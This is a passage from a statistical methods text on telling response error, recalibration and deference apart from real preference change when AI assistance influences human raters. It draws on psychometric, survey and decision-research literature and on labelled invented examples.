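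Hierarchical models help with both problems if they pool information across items as well as raters. *Moving Beyond Medical Exams* (2025) fits a hierarchical Bradley–Terry model to clinicians' judgments about mental healthcare. The model uses each clinician's judgments across all questions to smooth the results while preserving important differences between clinicians.

To check how well a model describes a rater, analysts compare each rating with its predicted probability. For a rating *x*, which is 1 for approval and 0 for disapproval, with a predicted probability of approval *P*, two common statistics are:

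outfit = average of (*x* − *P*)² ÷ [*P*(1 − *P*)]

infit = sum of (*x* − *P*)² ÷ sum of *P*(1 − *P*)

Infit and outfit should both be close to 1. By a common rule of thumb, values above 1.3 suggest more noise than the model predicts, and values below 0.7 suggest ratings that are too predictable. Outfit is very sensitive to rare, unexpected ratings. If a rater with 50 otherwise ordinary ratings rejects one answer that had a 98% chance of approval, outfit rises to about 2.0 but infit only to about 1.1. High outfit with normal infit may therefore mean an occasional slip, while high values of both suggest more general noise. Values that are too low could come from a rater copying an AI that usually agrees with the majority.

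The thresholds need checking too. Sachdeva and Boudol found that the language models' thresholds were out of order on some questions, which suggests that the response options didn't work as a scale. Krippendorff's alpha didn't reveal this, and was 0.76 for the question about violence.

### Raters who value different things

Like the Dawid–Skene model, all these models assume raters broadly agree about which answers are better. If seven of ten raters consistently prefer detailed answers and three consistently prefer cautious ones, a model with one scale and one precision for everybody will estimate that the detailed answers are 0.85 logits better and treat the minority's choices as noise. If AI critiques persuade one of the three to prefer detailed answers, the split becomes eight to two, and the estimated gap rises to 1.39 logits. An analyst who assumes answer quality hasn't changed will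 conclude assistance made raters 64% more precise.

Giving each rater their own precision exposes this problem, because the raters who prefer cautious answers will have negative precision. A better solution is to give the model more than one dimension:

log-odds of choosing A over B = *w*₁ × (A's advantage in detail) + *w*₂ × (A's advantage in caution)

The weights *w*₁ and *w*₂ describe how much a particular rater values each attribute. To estimate them, researchers need separate scores for detail and caution, and enough pairs in which the two attributes vary independently.

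Suppose a rater initially gives detail a weight of 1 and caution a weight of 0.5. If A is one point more detailed and B is one point more cautious, the rater chooses A 62% of the time. If assistance halves the rater's noise, both weights double and the share rises to 73%, as in the one-dimensional example. If the rater instead comes to value caution twice as much as detail, with weights of 0.5 for detail and 1 for caution, the share falls to 38%. A change in precision alone leaves the ratio of the weights the same, so a change in the ratio points to new priorities, new information or copying.

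## Telling response error from changed preferences with repeated choices

Asking for the same judgments again is the most direct way to find out whether a rater's preferences have changed, but one repetition isn't enough to distinguish change from error. If 18% of a rater's choices differ between two rounds, the rater could have constant preferences and a 10% error rate in each round, or could have made no errors and changed 18% of their preferences.

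Scores raise the same problem. A correlation of 0.60 between two rounds could mean that reliability is 0.60 and nobody has changed their mind. It could also mean that the scores contain no error and *stability*, the correlation between the underlying preferences on the two occasions, is 0.60. Any reliability and stability that multiply to 0.60 fit equally well.

### No opinion or a vague question

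Political scientists have argued about this problem since the 1960s. Philip Converse used surveys that asked the same Americans the same questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. People's answers correlated only weakly from one survey to the next, which Converse attributed to "non-attitudes", or a lack of real opinions. Achen (1975) disagreed in *Mass Political Attitudes and the Survey Response*. Using a model that allows for vagueness in the questions and response categories, Achen attributed nearly all the inconsistency to that vagueness rather than to the respondents.

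Zaller and Feldman (1992) list several other studies that agree with Achen and treat the fluctuations as measurement error around stable attitudes. They note that data from two points in time can't distinguish systematic change from random fluctuation, but they cite an analysis of surveys with three and five rounds that suggests almost all the instability is random.

That finding counts against real changes of opinion, but it doesn't settle the dispute, because Converse and Achen both expected random answers. They disagreed about why the answers were random. If preferences never change, a flip rate of 18% fits both a group in which everyone errs 10% of the time and one in which 36% of people choose at random and the rest never err. Even a third round doesn't help, because in both groups 73% of people give the same answer all three times. A fourth round does:

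| Four answers from one person | Everyone errs 10% of the time | 36% have no preference |
|---|---|---|
| All the same | 65.6% | 68.5% |
| Three to one | 29.5% | 18.0% |
| Two to two | 4.9% | 13.5% |

People without a preference split their answers evenly much more often than people with one, but an even split doesn't prove that a rater has no opinion. If the instructions are so vague that a rater reads them differently each time, the answers could look just as random.

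### Heise's three-round method

In 1969 the sociologist David Heise showed how a third round can separate reliability from stability. Suppose reliability is the same in all three rounds and the errors in different rounds are unrelated. By Spearman's formula, each recorded correlation is then reliability times stability:

*r*₁₂ = reliability × stability₁₂

*r*₂₃ = reliability × stability₂₃

The third correlation requires an assumption about how preferences change. Heise assumed a *Markov process*, in which preferences in the third round depend on those in the second but have no further connection to those in the first. The stabilities then multiply:

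*r*₁₃ = reliability × stability₁₂ × stability₂₃

Multiplying the first two equations and dividing by the third leaves only the reliability:

reliability = *r*₁₂ × *r*₂₃ ÷ *r*₁₃

For example, if neighbouring rounds correlate at 0.60 and the first and third at 0.50, reliability is 0.60 × 0.60 ÷ 0.50, or 0.72. Stability between neighbouring rounds is 0.60 ÷ 0.72, or 0.83, and between the first and third it is 0.50 ÷ 0.72, or 0.69.

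The method works because error lowers every correlation by the same factor, however far apart the rounds are, while changes in preference accumulate. The first and third rounds would also correlate at 0.60 if error were the only problem, but at 0.36 if change were. The software function *heise* does this calculation and, when there are more than three rounds, uses the first, middle and last by default.

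The same calculation works for two-way choices. When raters use both options equally often, the correlation between two rounds is 1 − 2 × flip rate, so the correlations in the example correspond to flip rates of 20%, 20% and 25%. The estimated error rate is then 7.6%, and an estimated 8.3% of preferences change between neighbouring rounds.

Constant reliability is a strong assumption when something happens between rounds. Valera, in *Two Path Analytic Models of Test-Retest Reliability*, applies the method to 74 adults who took a knowledge test once before training in family planning and twice afterwards. If training brings everyone to a similar level, their true scores vary less, so reliability falls even if the errors are no larger. Valera also uses a 1970 method by Wiley and Wiley, which instead assumes that error stays constant. AI assistance could change both the amount of error and the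 spread of opinions, so neither assumption is safe. If reliability changed, Heise's formula would still give the reliability of the middle round, but the stabilities would be wrong.

*Stability of three-wave simplex estimates of reliability* (1999) identifies two further problems. The first is that the estimates are imprecise, especially when stability is low. With normally distributed scores from 100 people, the reliability of 0.72 in the example has a standard error of about 0.11. If stability between neighbouring rounds were 0.50 instead of 0.83, the standard error would be about 0.36, making the estimate almost useless.

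The second problem is that small departures from the assumed process of change can cause a large bias. The three correlations in the example could also come from scores with a reliability of 0.80 and preferences that correlate at 0.75 between neighbouring rounds and 0.63 between the first and third. Under Heise's assumption, the correlation between the first and third rounds would be 0.56. This difference lowers the estimated reliability from 0.80 to 0.72. A difference like this could easily arise if part of each person's preference is permanent and the rest comes and goes.

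Temporary effects of AI assistance are a serious problem for the same reason. Suppose reliability is 0.72 and raters see AI critiques only in the second round. The critiques shift their preferences, and the effect partly wears off by the third round, so preferences in any two rounds correlate at 0.83. All three recorded correlations are then 0.60, and Heise's method gives a reliability of 0.60 and perfect stability because it counts the entire shift as error.

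### Asking twice in one session

The psychologist Michael Birnbaum's *true-and-error models* measure error more directly. They build on a 1971 paper by Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic, who wanted to know whether the preference reversals in their gambling research were real or due to error.

Researchers present each choice twice within a short session, scattered among many others, and may hold further sessions later. The models assume that preferences don't change within a session, so a reversal within one is an error. Preferences may change between sessions. If a person truly prefers A in a share *p* of sessions and errs at rate *e*, the possible pairs of answers within a session have these probabilities:

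| Answers in one session | Probability |
|---|---|
| A both times | *p*(1 − *e*)² + (1 − *p*)*e*² |
| A, then B | *e*(1 − *e*) |
| B, then A | *e*(1 − *e*) |
| B both times | *pe*² + (1 − *p*)(1 − *e*)² |

The probability of a reversal doesn't depend on *p*, so researchers can estimate the error rate from the reversals and then estimate *p* from the consistent answers. *True-and-error models violate independence and yet they are testable* (Birnbaum, 2013) gives an example in which someone picks one option both times in 50 of 100 sessions, the other both times in 30, and one of each in 20. The 20 reversals imply an error rate of 11%, and the consistent answers then imply that the person truly prefers the first option in 63% of sessions. If the person had instead had an independent 60% chance of picking that option each time, they would have picked it twice in only about 36 sessions.

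The data can also contradict the model. It predicts that A-then-B and B-then-A will be equally common, so 25 reversals in one direction and five in the other would be evidence against it. Such an imbalance could arise if preferences shifted in one direction during the sessions.

*Separating response variability from structural inconsistency* (Birnbaum and Bahra, 2012) shows why this analysis can matter more than the totals. In its hypothetical example, Jane and Joe each choose twice per session between a gamble and a clearly worse one. Over 20 sessions, Jane picks the worse gamble 13 times out of 40 and Joe 12 times. But Jane chooses differently the second time in nine sessions, which implies an error rate of 34%. Errors alone would lead her to pick the worse gamble both times in about 2.3 sessions, and she does so in two. Joe chooses differently the second time in only four sessions, which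 implies an error rate of 11%. Errors alone would almost never lead him to pick the worse gamble both times, but he does so in four sessions. Joe is estimated to truly prefer the worse gamble 24% of the time, while Jane may never prefer it.

In their own experiments, 102 students made choices of this kind. The median error rate was 17%, slightly above the 11% to 16% that Clayton and colleagues' conjoint studies imply. The model appeared to fit seven of the students poorly.

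True-and-error models allow harder choices to have higher error rates. If preferences don't change, the flip rate for each choice should be the same between sessions as within them, whatever its error rate. Researchers can therefore compare the two flip rates without assuming that all choices are equally error-prone.

Error rates could also depend on which option a person prefers, and this is harder to detect. Lee (2018), in *Bayesian methods for analyzing true-and-error models*, analysed data from 107 people who each made two choices twice. The first model had a single error rate, the second had one for each choice, and the third had a separate rate for each preference within each choice. The data favoured the first model over the third by odds of 1.45 to 1, and over the second by 3.66 to 1. Lee considers this evidence too weak to choose between the models. It would therefore be hard to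 show, with an experiment of similar size, that AI assistance had made errors more common in one direction than the other.

In these models, a "true preference" is whatever stays the same throughout a session. If a rater is impatient one day, or misreads an ambiguous answer the same way twice, the model counts the resulting choices as that day's preference. If the rater returns to normal in the next session, the model counts that as a change in preference.

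### Preferences that drift between sessions

Birnbaum and Wan (2020), in *MARTER*, combine the true-and-error model with a Markov process. A person's preference can stay the same or change from one session to the next, with probabilities that depend only on their current preference.

Suppose each preference has a 5% chance of reversing between neighbouring sessions. About 20% of preferences will differ between sessions five apart, and 33% between sessions ten apart. These figures are lower than 25% and 50% because some preferences reverse and then reverse back. With an error rate of 10%, the flip rate is 18% within a session, 21% between neighbouring sessions, 31% between sessions five apart and 39% between sessions ten apart, whereas error alone would keep it at 18% however far apart the sessions were.

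Birnbaum tests for this pattern by counting the reversals between every pair of sessions and correlating the counts with the gap between the sessions. The test then repeats the calculation with the order of the answers to each choice randomly shuffled, to find out how large a correlation chance would produce. In *Testing Transitivity of Preference in Individuals*, Birnbaum (2021) had 22 people make each choice 60 times, twice in each of 30 sessions. Reversals increased with the gap for 21 people. The increase was statistically significant for all but seven, and four of those seven seemed to have the same preferences throughout.

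Fading memory could explain some of this, but if preferences are constant and people err less than half the time, the flip rate can't exceed 50% even when they have completely forgotten their earlier choices.

Some people reversed far more often than that. Birnbaum reports that 18 of the 136 people in an earlier series of experiments reversed all 20 choices in a set between at least one pair of sessions. One of them eventually reversed 60 out of 60 choices. Birnbaum and Wan describe how this person answered perfectly consistently by the seventh session of the first day, had similar preferences at the start of the second day a week later, and gave exactly the opposite answers by that day's eighth session. Neither chance errors nor forgetting can plausibly explain this. The person may have changed their mind about risk or come to understand the task differently.

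The test needs a lot of data. Birnbaum and Wan simulated 100 people whose preferences drifted gradually over 20 sessions, and the test found a significant increase in reversals for only 30 of them. A non-significant result is therefore weak evidence that someone's preferences stayed the same.

Birnbaum and Wan also propose an experiment that resembles a test of AI assistance. Students would come in for an hour a week for 20 weeks and complete ten short sessions each time, with every choice appearing twice per session. Half would take a course in decision-making. If the course changed how they made decisions, the probabilities of moving from one preference to another should change only in that group.

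### The dispute over independence

Birnbaum developed much of this argument in a dispute with Michel Regenwetter and colleagues. Regenwetter's group had studied whether preferences are *transitive*, meaning that anyone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. Eighteen people each made 800 choices in one sitting, and each pair of gambles in the three main sets appeared 20 times. Their statistical test treated the 20 answers to each pair as independent draws with a fixed probability, like tosses of a weighted coin.

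Birnbaum objected that this is wrong if preferences change. Someone who picks A in eight sessions and then B in the next 12 has changed their mind once and made no errors, but they pick B 60% of the time, like someone who tosses a coin weighted 60–40 toward B. When Birnbaum reanalysed the group's data, reversals increased with the gap for 17 of the 18 people, and the increase was significant for nine of them.

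In *Reply*, Cha, Choi and colleagues (2013), including Regenwetter, used a different test, which counts how often a person switches between successive presentations of the same pair. Only 17 of 540 results were significant, about what chance would produce. They also simulated independent choices and found that the false-positive rate of Birnbaum's test varied between 4.3% and 6.4%, when it should have been 5%. No participant had significant results in all three sets of gambles, although the sets were mixed together in the same sitting.

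The two sets of results are compatible if the choices were slightly dependent. A test of 20 answers about one pair can easily miss a small effect, while Birnbaum's test combines ten pairs. In Cha and colleagues' own calculations, Birnbaum's gap test was significant for five of the 18 people in each set. Chance would produce about one, and a false-positive rate of 6.4% can't explain the difference. Cha and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption of independence might be slightly wrong, but argue that it may do little harm if it is close to true.

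Their other objection is more relevant to AI assistance. If preferences can change at any moment, a true-and-error model can explain any data, because every answer might have been sincere when the person gave it. Researchers can test the model only if they assume that preferences stay fixed within each session. Cha and colleagues call this assumption arbitrary, because the researcher decides where sessions begin and end, and the participant doesn't know.

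Birnbaum and Wan simulated people whose preferences could change between the two presentations in a session, which violates the assumption. A check of the model's fit detected the problem in all six scenarios. But each scenario had 10,000 sessions, and the check used patterns across three related choices. With a single two-way choice, changes within a session can look exactly like errors.

Researchers can keep sessions short to limit how much preferences change within a session. In the EvalGen study, participants revised their grading criteria while grading. If raters do this between the two presentations of an item, researchers will overestimate the error rate and underestimate how much preferences change from one session to the next.

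### How many preferences changed in the invented experiment

In the invented experiment, unassisted raters reversed 18% of their choices between two rounds, and raters who saw an AI recommendation in the second round reversed 26%. Let *f* be the flip rate that error alone would produce and *s* the share of preferences that changed. When a preference hasn't changed, the two answers differ with probability *f*. When it has changed, they differ unless an error hides the change, which has probability 1 − *f*. This gives:

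observed flips = (1 − *s*)*f* + *s*(1 − *f*) = *f* + *s*(1 − 2*f*)

If raters err 10% of the time in both rounds, *f* is 18%. If the observed rate is 26%, *s* is 0.08 ÷ 0.64, or 12.5%. This is more than the eight-point difference between the observed rate and *f* because some changes in preference coincided with errors and left the answer the same.

But assistance may also change the error rate. If it cuts errors in the second round from 10% to 5%, *f* becomes 0.10 × 0.95 + 0.90 × 0.05, or 14%, and *s* rises to 0.12 ÷ 0.72, or 16.7%. The same observed flip rate could mean anything from no changes to a change in one preference in five:

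| Error rate with assistance | Flips from error alone | Changed preferences if 26% flip | Changed preferences if 18% flip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 20.0% | 10.0% |
| 5% | 14% | 16.7% | 5.6% |
| 10% | 18% | 12.5% | 0% |
| 15% | 22% | 7.1% | Impossible |
| 20% | 26% | 0% | Impossible |

The last column shows that equal flip rates in the two groups do not mean assistance has no effect. If assistance halves the error rate, a flip rate of 18% means that 5.6% of preferences changed. In the combinations marked "impossible", error alone would produce a flip rate above 18%.

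### Repeating choices in the assisted session

To find the right row of the table, researchers can show some pairs twice within the assisted session, with the AI recommendation both times. They should do the same in the unassisted sessions, because the 18% baseline may include drift as well as error. The share of changed preferences is then:

1 − 2*s* = (1 − 2 × flips between rounds) ÷ √[(1 − 2 × flips within round 1) × (1 − 2 × flips within round 2)]

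This is Spearman's correction again, with each rater's consistency within a session taking the place of reliability.

Suppose raters reverse 13% of repeated choices within each unassisted session and 9.5% within the assisted one. In the unassisted group, 1 − 2*s* is 0.64 ÷ 0.74, so 6.8% of preferences drifted over the two weeks. In the assisted group, it is 0.48 ÷ √(0.74 × 0.81), so 19.0% changed, about 12 percentage points more than drift alone would explain.

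Only a few repeats are needed. If each of the 20 assisted raters judges 20 pairs twice, the estimate of 9.5% has a standard error of about 1.5 points, assuming the raters are similarly consistent. That error would move the 19.0% by less than one point. Differences between raters matter more, because a single rater who reverses every choice between rounds can raise the estimated share of changed preferences by about five points.

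Memory is a greater threat. Suppose raters err 10% of the time and their preferences never change, but on 30% of the repeated pairs they remember their first answer and give it again. Flips within each session fall from 18% to 12.6%, while flips between sessions two weeks apart stay at 18%. The formula then gives an estimate that 7.2% of preferences changed. Comparison with an unassisted group would reveal the problem if memory affected both groups equally. But if an AI critique makes pairs more memorable, so that assisted raters remember half of their answers, the estimate for their group is 9.1%. The difference of about two points would look like an effect of the AI on preferences.

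It helps to separate the repeats with other choices. In one of Birnbaum and Bahra's studies, at least 107 others came between two presentations of the same choice.

A visible recommendation causes a different problem, because raters who copy it can appear to have changed their preferences. Suppose raters copy the AI on a quarter of the pairs, and half of those recommendations go against the rater's first choice. Their own error rate is 10%, and their preferences never change. They copy the same recommendation at both presentations, so they never reverse themselves on those pairs. Flips within the assisted session fall to 13.5%, which looks like greater care, while flips between rounds rise to 26%. The formula gives an estimate of 14.9% for the share of preferences that changed, when the true share is zero.

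Hiding the recommendation at the second presentation would prevent raters from copying it again, but the repeat could then no longer measure how the recommendation affects errors. A rater who reversed their choice could be making an ordinary error or returning to a preference they had never given up.

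## From a changed rating to a changed preference: the argument and its test

Repeated choices can separate error from change, but they can't show whether an AI caused the change or whether raters only copied it. To conclude that AI assistance has changed what raters prefer, researchers need five premises:

1. Assisted ratings differ from the same raters' earlier ratings more than unassisted repeats do.
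2. The assistance caused the excess.
3. The excess is not just a change in response error or in how raters use the scale.
4. The excess is not just the correction of mistaken facts.
5. Raters are not just deferring to the AI.

One experiment can test all five if every rater first judges the items without help and then joins one of three groups at random:

| Group | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3, some weeks later |
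|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat | No assistance | No assistance | No assistance |
| Sham | No assistance | AI text about the answers, without a recommendation | No assistance |
| Assisted | No assistance | AI text with a recommendation, in a direction chosen at random | No assistance |

All three groups judge some of the items twice within each round. Researchers need the premise about corrected facts only to show that what raters want from an answer has changed. Those who count new factual beliefs as a preference shift can leave it out.

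### More change than unassisted repeats

In a before-and-after comparison, the ratings might have changed even without assistance. The repeat group provides a baseline for that change because its members rate again over the same weeks without assistance.

Chance can also produce changes that look like persuasion. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had 53 people rate how immoral various acts were on a nine-point scale. A chatbot then tried to lower ratings above five and raise ratings below five. The average low rating rose from 3.2 to 4.4, the average high rating fell from 7.5 to 7.0, and both changes remained two weeks later. Ratings of scenarios that people had not discussed in moral terms stayed the same on average.

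Extreme ratings tend to move towards the average when people repeat them, because some were extreme only by chance. If all the first ratings averaged 6 and had a reliability of 0.8, this *regression to the mean* would raise the low ratings by about 0.6 points and lower the high ones by about 0.3, even without persuasion. The unchanged control average doesn't rule this out, because it combines high ratings, which would fall, with low ratings, which would rise. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses excluded regression to the mean. Choosing the chatbot's direction at random would have avoided the problem.

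### What caused the excess

Researchers can assign raters to the groups at random. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) proposes randomising cases instead, so that a decision-maker sees the AI's recommendation on some cases and not on others. Either way, the comparison shows only that something about the assisted condition changed the ratings. Assisted raters also read more text, spend longer on each item and get a reason to think again, any of which could change their ratings.

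*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* reports an experiment in which people judged whether 12 faces looked more happy or more sad on average, saw an AI's answer, and could then change their own. Some people will revise an answer whenever they get the chance. The researchers also ran a version with only human participants, which helps isolate what is specific to AI but doesn't isolate the effect of being allowed to answer again.

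The sham group controls for the second chance, the extra time and the extra text. Its raters see AI-written text of the same length, which restates the answers without favouring either. They should also believe they are getting AI help, because if only the assisted group believes this, a placebo effect could account for some of the difference between the groups. *AI enhances our performance, I have no doubt* (2023) reports that people with a fake AI system performed better and responded faster, even when the researchers had told them to expect poor performance.

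The effects an experiment can measure depend on what the sham group sees. In *Deflecting the Value Compass*, Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026) asked 200 US adults to write advice for people facing real dilemmas. Some first discussed the dilemma with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, each instructed not to recommend anything. The others read a fixed text that combined considerations from the same three models. Compared with the readers, people who had a conversation shifted towards personal rather than social values by 0.31 to 0.43 scale points. Both groups saw AI-written considerations, so this difference reflects the conversation. Measuring any effect of the considerations themselves would require another group that saw no AI text.

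### Altered error and recalibration

Assistance could make raters more careless or more careful without changing their preferences. Repeated ratings within each session help account for this possibility. In the invented experiment, the estimated share of preferences changed by assistance, based on these repeats, was about 12 percentage points higher than the share changed by drift.

Scores can also change through *recalibration*, a change in how people use a scale without a change in their opinion. Health researchers study it as one form of *response shift*. *Response shift in patient-reported outcomes* (Vanier, Oort and colleagues, 2021) traces the term to a 1979 study of a course designed to make people less dogmatic. People rated themselves as more dogmatic afterwards, although interviews suggested that the course had helped. The researchers attributed the higher ratings to the course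 changing people's idea of what counts as dogmatic.

Vanier and colleagues also give the example of a person who rates their back pain at 5 out of 10, experiences the much worse pain of renal colic, and then rates the same back pain at 3. AI assistance could affect raters in the same way. After reading a critique that lists eight faults, a rater might give a 5 to an answer they would once have given a 7, because they now expect more from a 7.

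Response shift can also involve *reprioritisation*, in which people change how much weight they give to different parts of what they are judging, or *reconceptualisation*, in which they redefine what they are judging. A rater who comes to care more about caution than detail has reprioritised. Unlike recalibration, reprioritisation is a change in preference, so researchers shouldn't remove every kind of response shift from their results.

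One way to detect recalibration is the *then-test*, in which people rate, after an intervention, how things were before it. *Patient-Reported Outcomes Measurement in Radiation Oncology* describes a patient whose pain score fell from 8 before radiotherapy to 5 afterwards. Looking back, the patient thinks the 8 should have been a 6, so by his current standard the improvement is one point instead of three. Raters could rescore their first impressions of an answer in the same way.

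The then-test is weak because it relies on memory. People partly infer their past state from their present one and from whether they expect to have changed, so they may "remember" a difference that never existed. It is also unclear what would count as evidence against response shift. *Response shifting* reviews 14 studies that looked for it with qualitative methods, and all 14 inferred that it had occurred. Asking people to choose between two answers avoids most of the problem, as it does with changes in severity.

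### Corrected facts

Researchers can measure how much of the change comes from corrected facts by including pairs with a known better answer and recommending the better or the worse one at random.

In this invented example, raters working without help switch from the worse answer to the better one 30% of the time, and from the better to the worse 12% of the time. When the AI recommends against their first choice, these rates rise to 50% and 20%. If raters simply copied the AI on 9% of pairs, the second rate would rise to 20% (0.09 + 0.91 × 0.12 ≈ 0.20), but the first would rise only to 36%. The remaining 14 points suggest that raters found the AI's case more convincing when it was correct.

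The random direction is even more useful for the many comparisons that have no factual answer. *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (2026) describes one language model that promoted judgments based on duties and another that promoted judgments based on consequences. If people move toward whichever kind of judgment their model promoted, the two models can't both be correcting the same mistake.

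They could still both be informative, because each could mention true facts the other leaves out. Researchers can check this by asking raters what they believe about each answer, or by adding a group that receives the facts without the AI's argument. *Interactions with large language models increase support for refugees* (2026) reports an experiment with both this kind of static-information group and a neutral group. If raters with the same factual beliefs still choose differently after assistance, corrected facts are an unlikely explanation.

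### Deference

Deference has long been a problem for psychologists who study conformity. *Quantifying compliance and acceptance through public and private social conformity* (Sowden, Koletsi and colleagues, 2018) defines *compliance* as conforming in public but not in private, and *acceptance* as coming to hold the group's view. It notes that most measures of conformity don't separate the two.

In *Social Conformity in Autism*, Lazzaro, Weidinger and colleagues (2018) used three memory tests to separate lasting changes in memory from compliance. Forty-four people, half of them autistic, saw a series of words and later judged whether particular words had been in it. In the second test, they sometimes saw unanimous wrong answers, supposedly from four other participants or four computer programs. Before the third test, the researchers told them that those answers had been random. If an error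 persisted in the third test, the researchers counted it as a lasting change in memory, and if it disappeared, they counted it as compliance. For 20 words per person, the second test showed no other answers, which gave a baseline for ordinary forgetting.

In round 3 of the rating experiment, researchers can likewise truthfully tell raters that the direction of each recommendation was random, which removes the main reason to defer to the recommendations. Some raters might still repeat their round 2 answers to seem consistent. Researchers can make this less likely by inviting raters to round 3 as if it were a separate study.

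Even a lasting change in ratings may not reflect a changed preference. In the third experiment of *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (Vicente and Matute, 2023), 197 people classified simulated tissue samples by which of two colours was more common. A fictitious AI was usually right but always wrong about one type of sample. People who began without the AI misclassified 7% of these samples, while people who began with it still misclassified 33% after the researchers had switched it off. The second group probably hadn't come to prefer wrong diagnoses, but they may have learned the AI's rule or stopped looking closely. Researchers can detect such habits using items with known answers, but on matters of taste a habit can look identical to a preference.

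The result also depends on when round 3 takes place. In Rahman and colleagues' experiment, the shift in values had shrunk almost to zero by the next task. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports that AI conversations moved people's attitudes by 12.9 percentage points immediately, but by only 1.9 points at a follow-up five to ten months later. An opinion may be sincere and still fade, so a change that has disappeared by round 3 doesn't prove deference. Researchers who find that a change has lasted should report how long it lasted.

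### Distortion or better judgment

Whether a lasting change of preference is a distortion depends on which preference deserves more weight, the earlier one or the later one.

Some economists favour the preferences people reach after reflection. Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020), in *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, argue that "untutored" choices may reflect mistakes, so they show people where their choices conflict with principles of rational choice and let them reconsider. Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, used a similar method, but first asked people whether they wanted their choices between lotteries to follow principles such as transitivity. About 85% did, while only about 10% chose versions of the principles designed to be unappealing, so people weren't just agreeing with everything. Many then broke the principles they had chosen. When the researchers pointed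 this out, people changed their lottery choices in 47% of cases and gave up the principle in 13%. In just over a third, they changed neither.

Nielsen and Rehbeck regard the revised choices as closer to what people want to express, because people made them with more information. By this reasoning, a rater's assisted preference could be better than the unassisted one.

The opposing view is that whoever organises the reflection can influence the result. *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026) describes methods like Nielsen and Rehbeck's as involving "education" or "preaching". Nielsen and Rehbeck's participants at least compared their own principles with their own choices, and had no default option to follow. An AI critique introduces considerations that the AI selected, which gives the AI much more opportunity to influence the result.

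If someone acts differently after manipulation, their preference may have changed, or it may have stayed the same and been overridden. Their choices alone can't show which, because both descriptions fit the same behaviour. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) gives a formal version of this problem. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, distinguish permissible changes from manipulation and draw attention to people's preferences about how their own preferences change. For example, a rater might welcome persuasion by a good argument but object to being worn down by repetition.

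Preserving raters' original preferences isn't a neutral solution either, since their first opinions may have been hasty. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) notes that some researchers have suggested aiming for stable preferences, but that there has been little work on what an AI should optimise when preferences can change.

Researchers could still gather relevant evidence after round 3 by showing all raters the critiques for both sides, along with their own earlier choices, and asking for a final decision. If raters who first saw opposite recommendations now agree, the critiques probably helped them reach a considered view. If each group still favours the side it saw first, the AI's choice of which side to recommend determined the result, and it is much harder to defend calling that a better-considered preference.

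### Movement towards the recommendation

The flip rate counts every changed choice, including changes away from the AI's recommendation. Measuring movement towards the recommendation is more informative. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes two common measures. The *switch fraction* is how often people abandon their first answer for the AI's. For scores, the *weight of advice* is how far people move as a share of the distance to the recommendation:

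weight of advice = (final score − first score) ÷ (recommended score − first score)

A rater who moves from 40 to 50 after a recommendation of 60 has a weight of advice of 0.5.

In the invented experiment with a 26% flip rate, suppose the AI recommends each rater's first choice on a random half of the pairs and the other answer on the rest. For unassisted raters, researchers choose recommendations in the same way but don't show them:

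| Second round | Flips when the AI opposes the first choice | Flips when it agrees | Overall flip rate | Share choosing the recommended answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unassisted | 18% | 18% | 18% | 50% |
| Assistance only distracts raters | 26% | 26% | 26% | 50% |
| Raters copy the AI on a quarter of pairs | 38.5% | 13.5% | 26% | 62.5% |

The last column distinguishes distraction from influence, which the overall flip rate can't do. It doesn't distinguish copying from persuasion, so researchers need to measure it again in round 3.

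When ratings are scores, unassisted raters also need to be assigned a recommendation they don't see. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) reports an average weight of advice of 0.41 for forecasts made with a personal AI. The calculation excluded cases where the forecast and the advice were close, and limited every ratio to between 0 and 1. Limits like these stop a few extreme ratios from dominating the average, but they also turn noise into apparent influence. Suppose raters ignore a recommendation 20 points above their first score, and their second score is equally likely to be 10 points higher or lower by chance. Their ratios are 0.5 and −0.5, which average zero. If the analyst replaces negative ratios with zero, the average becomes 0.25.

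Looking only at average scores can cause the opposite mistake. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) reports that people gave similar amounts to charity whether they got advice from a language model, a person or no one. When advisers suggested an amount, the model's suggestions averaged about £37 of the £97 and the human advisers' about £36. If people would have given about that much anyway, they could have followed the advice closely without changing the average.

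### Crossover or parallel groups

Each rater works in one condition in a *parallel* design and in both, in a random order, in a *crossover* design. A crossover needs fewer raters because comparing people with themselves removes many of the differences between them. If a rater's results in the two conditions correlate at 0.6, a crossover with 20 raters is as precise as a parallel design with 100. Adjusting for each rater's round 1 results would cut the number needed in the parallel design to 64.

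The saving depends on the effect of assistance disappearing before the unassisted period begins. Dwan, Li and colleagues (2019), in *CONSORT 2010 statement*, a guideline for reporting medical crossover trials, call a persisting effect *carry-over*. They recommend a *washout* period to let it wear off, and consider crossovers most suitable for reversible, short-lived effects. A lasting change in preference is carry-over by definition, so it would contaminate the crossover comparison meant to detect it.

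Vicente and Matute's third experiment was a crossover and shows how much this matters:

| Order | Errors with AI | Errors without AI | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI first | 37% | 33% | 4 points |
| AI second | 37% | 7% | 30 points |

A standard crossover analysis would average the two differences and estimate that the AI added about 17 points. Comparing only the first phases, as in a parallel design, gives an estimate of 30 points.

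Analysts used to test for carry-over and discard the second period if they found it. Dwan and colleagues advise against this because the test has little power and choosing an analysis based on the test's result biases the estimate. The three-group design avoids the problem because no one has an unassisted comparison period after assistance. Round 3 is designed to detect carry-over by comparing raters who had assistance with the repeat and sham groups at the same time.

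Crossovers are still useful for studying temporary effects, such as whether a display speeds up rating. They can also help when a whole labelling team must use the same display. *Reporting of cluster randomised crossover trials* notes that switching groups between conditions can largely make up for the precision lost by randomising groups instead of individuals.

### Forty raters, not 4,000 choices

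The eight-point difference in the invented experiment looks overwhelming if an analyst treats all the choices as independent. With 2,000 choices per group and an average flip rate of 22%, the standard error is:

√(0.22 × 0.78 × 2 ÷ 2,000) = 0.013

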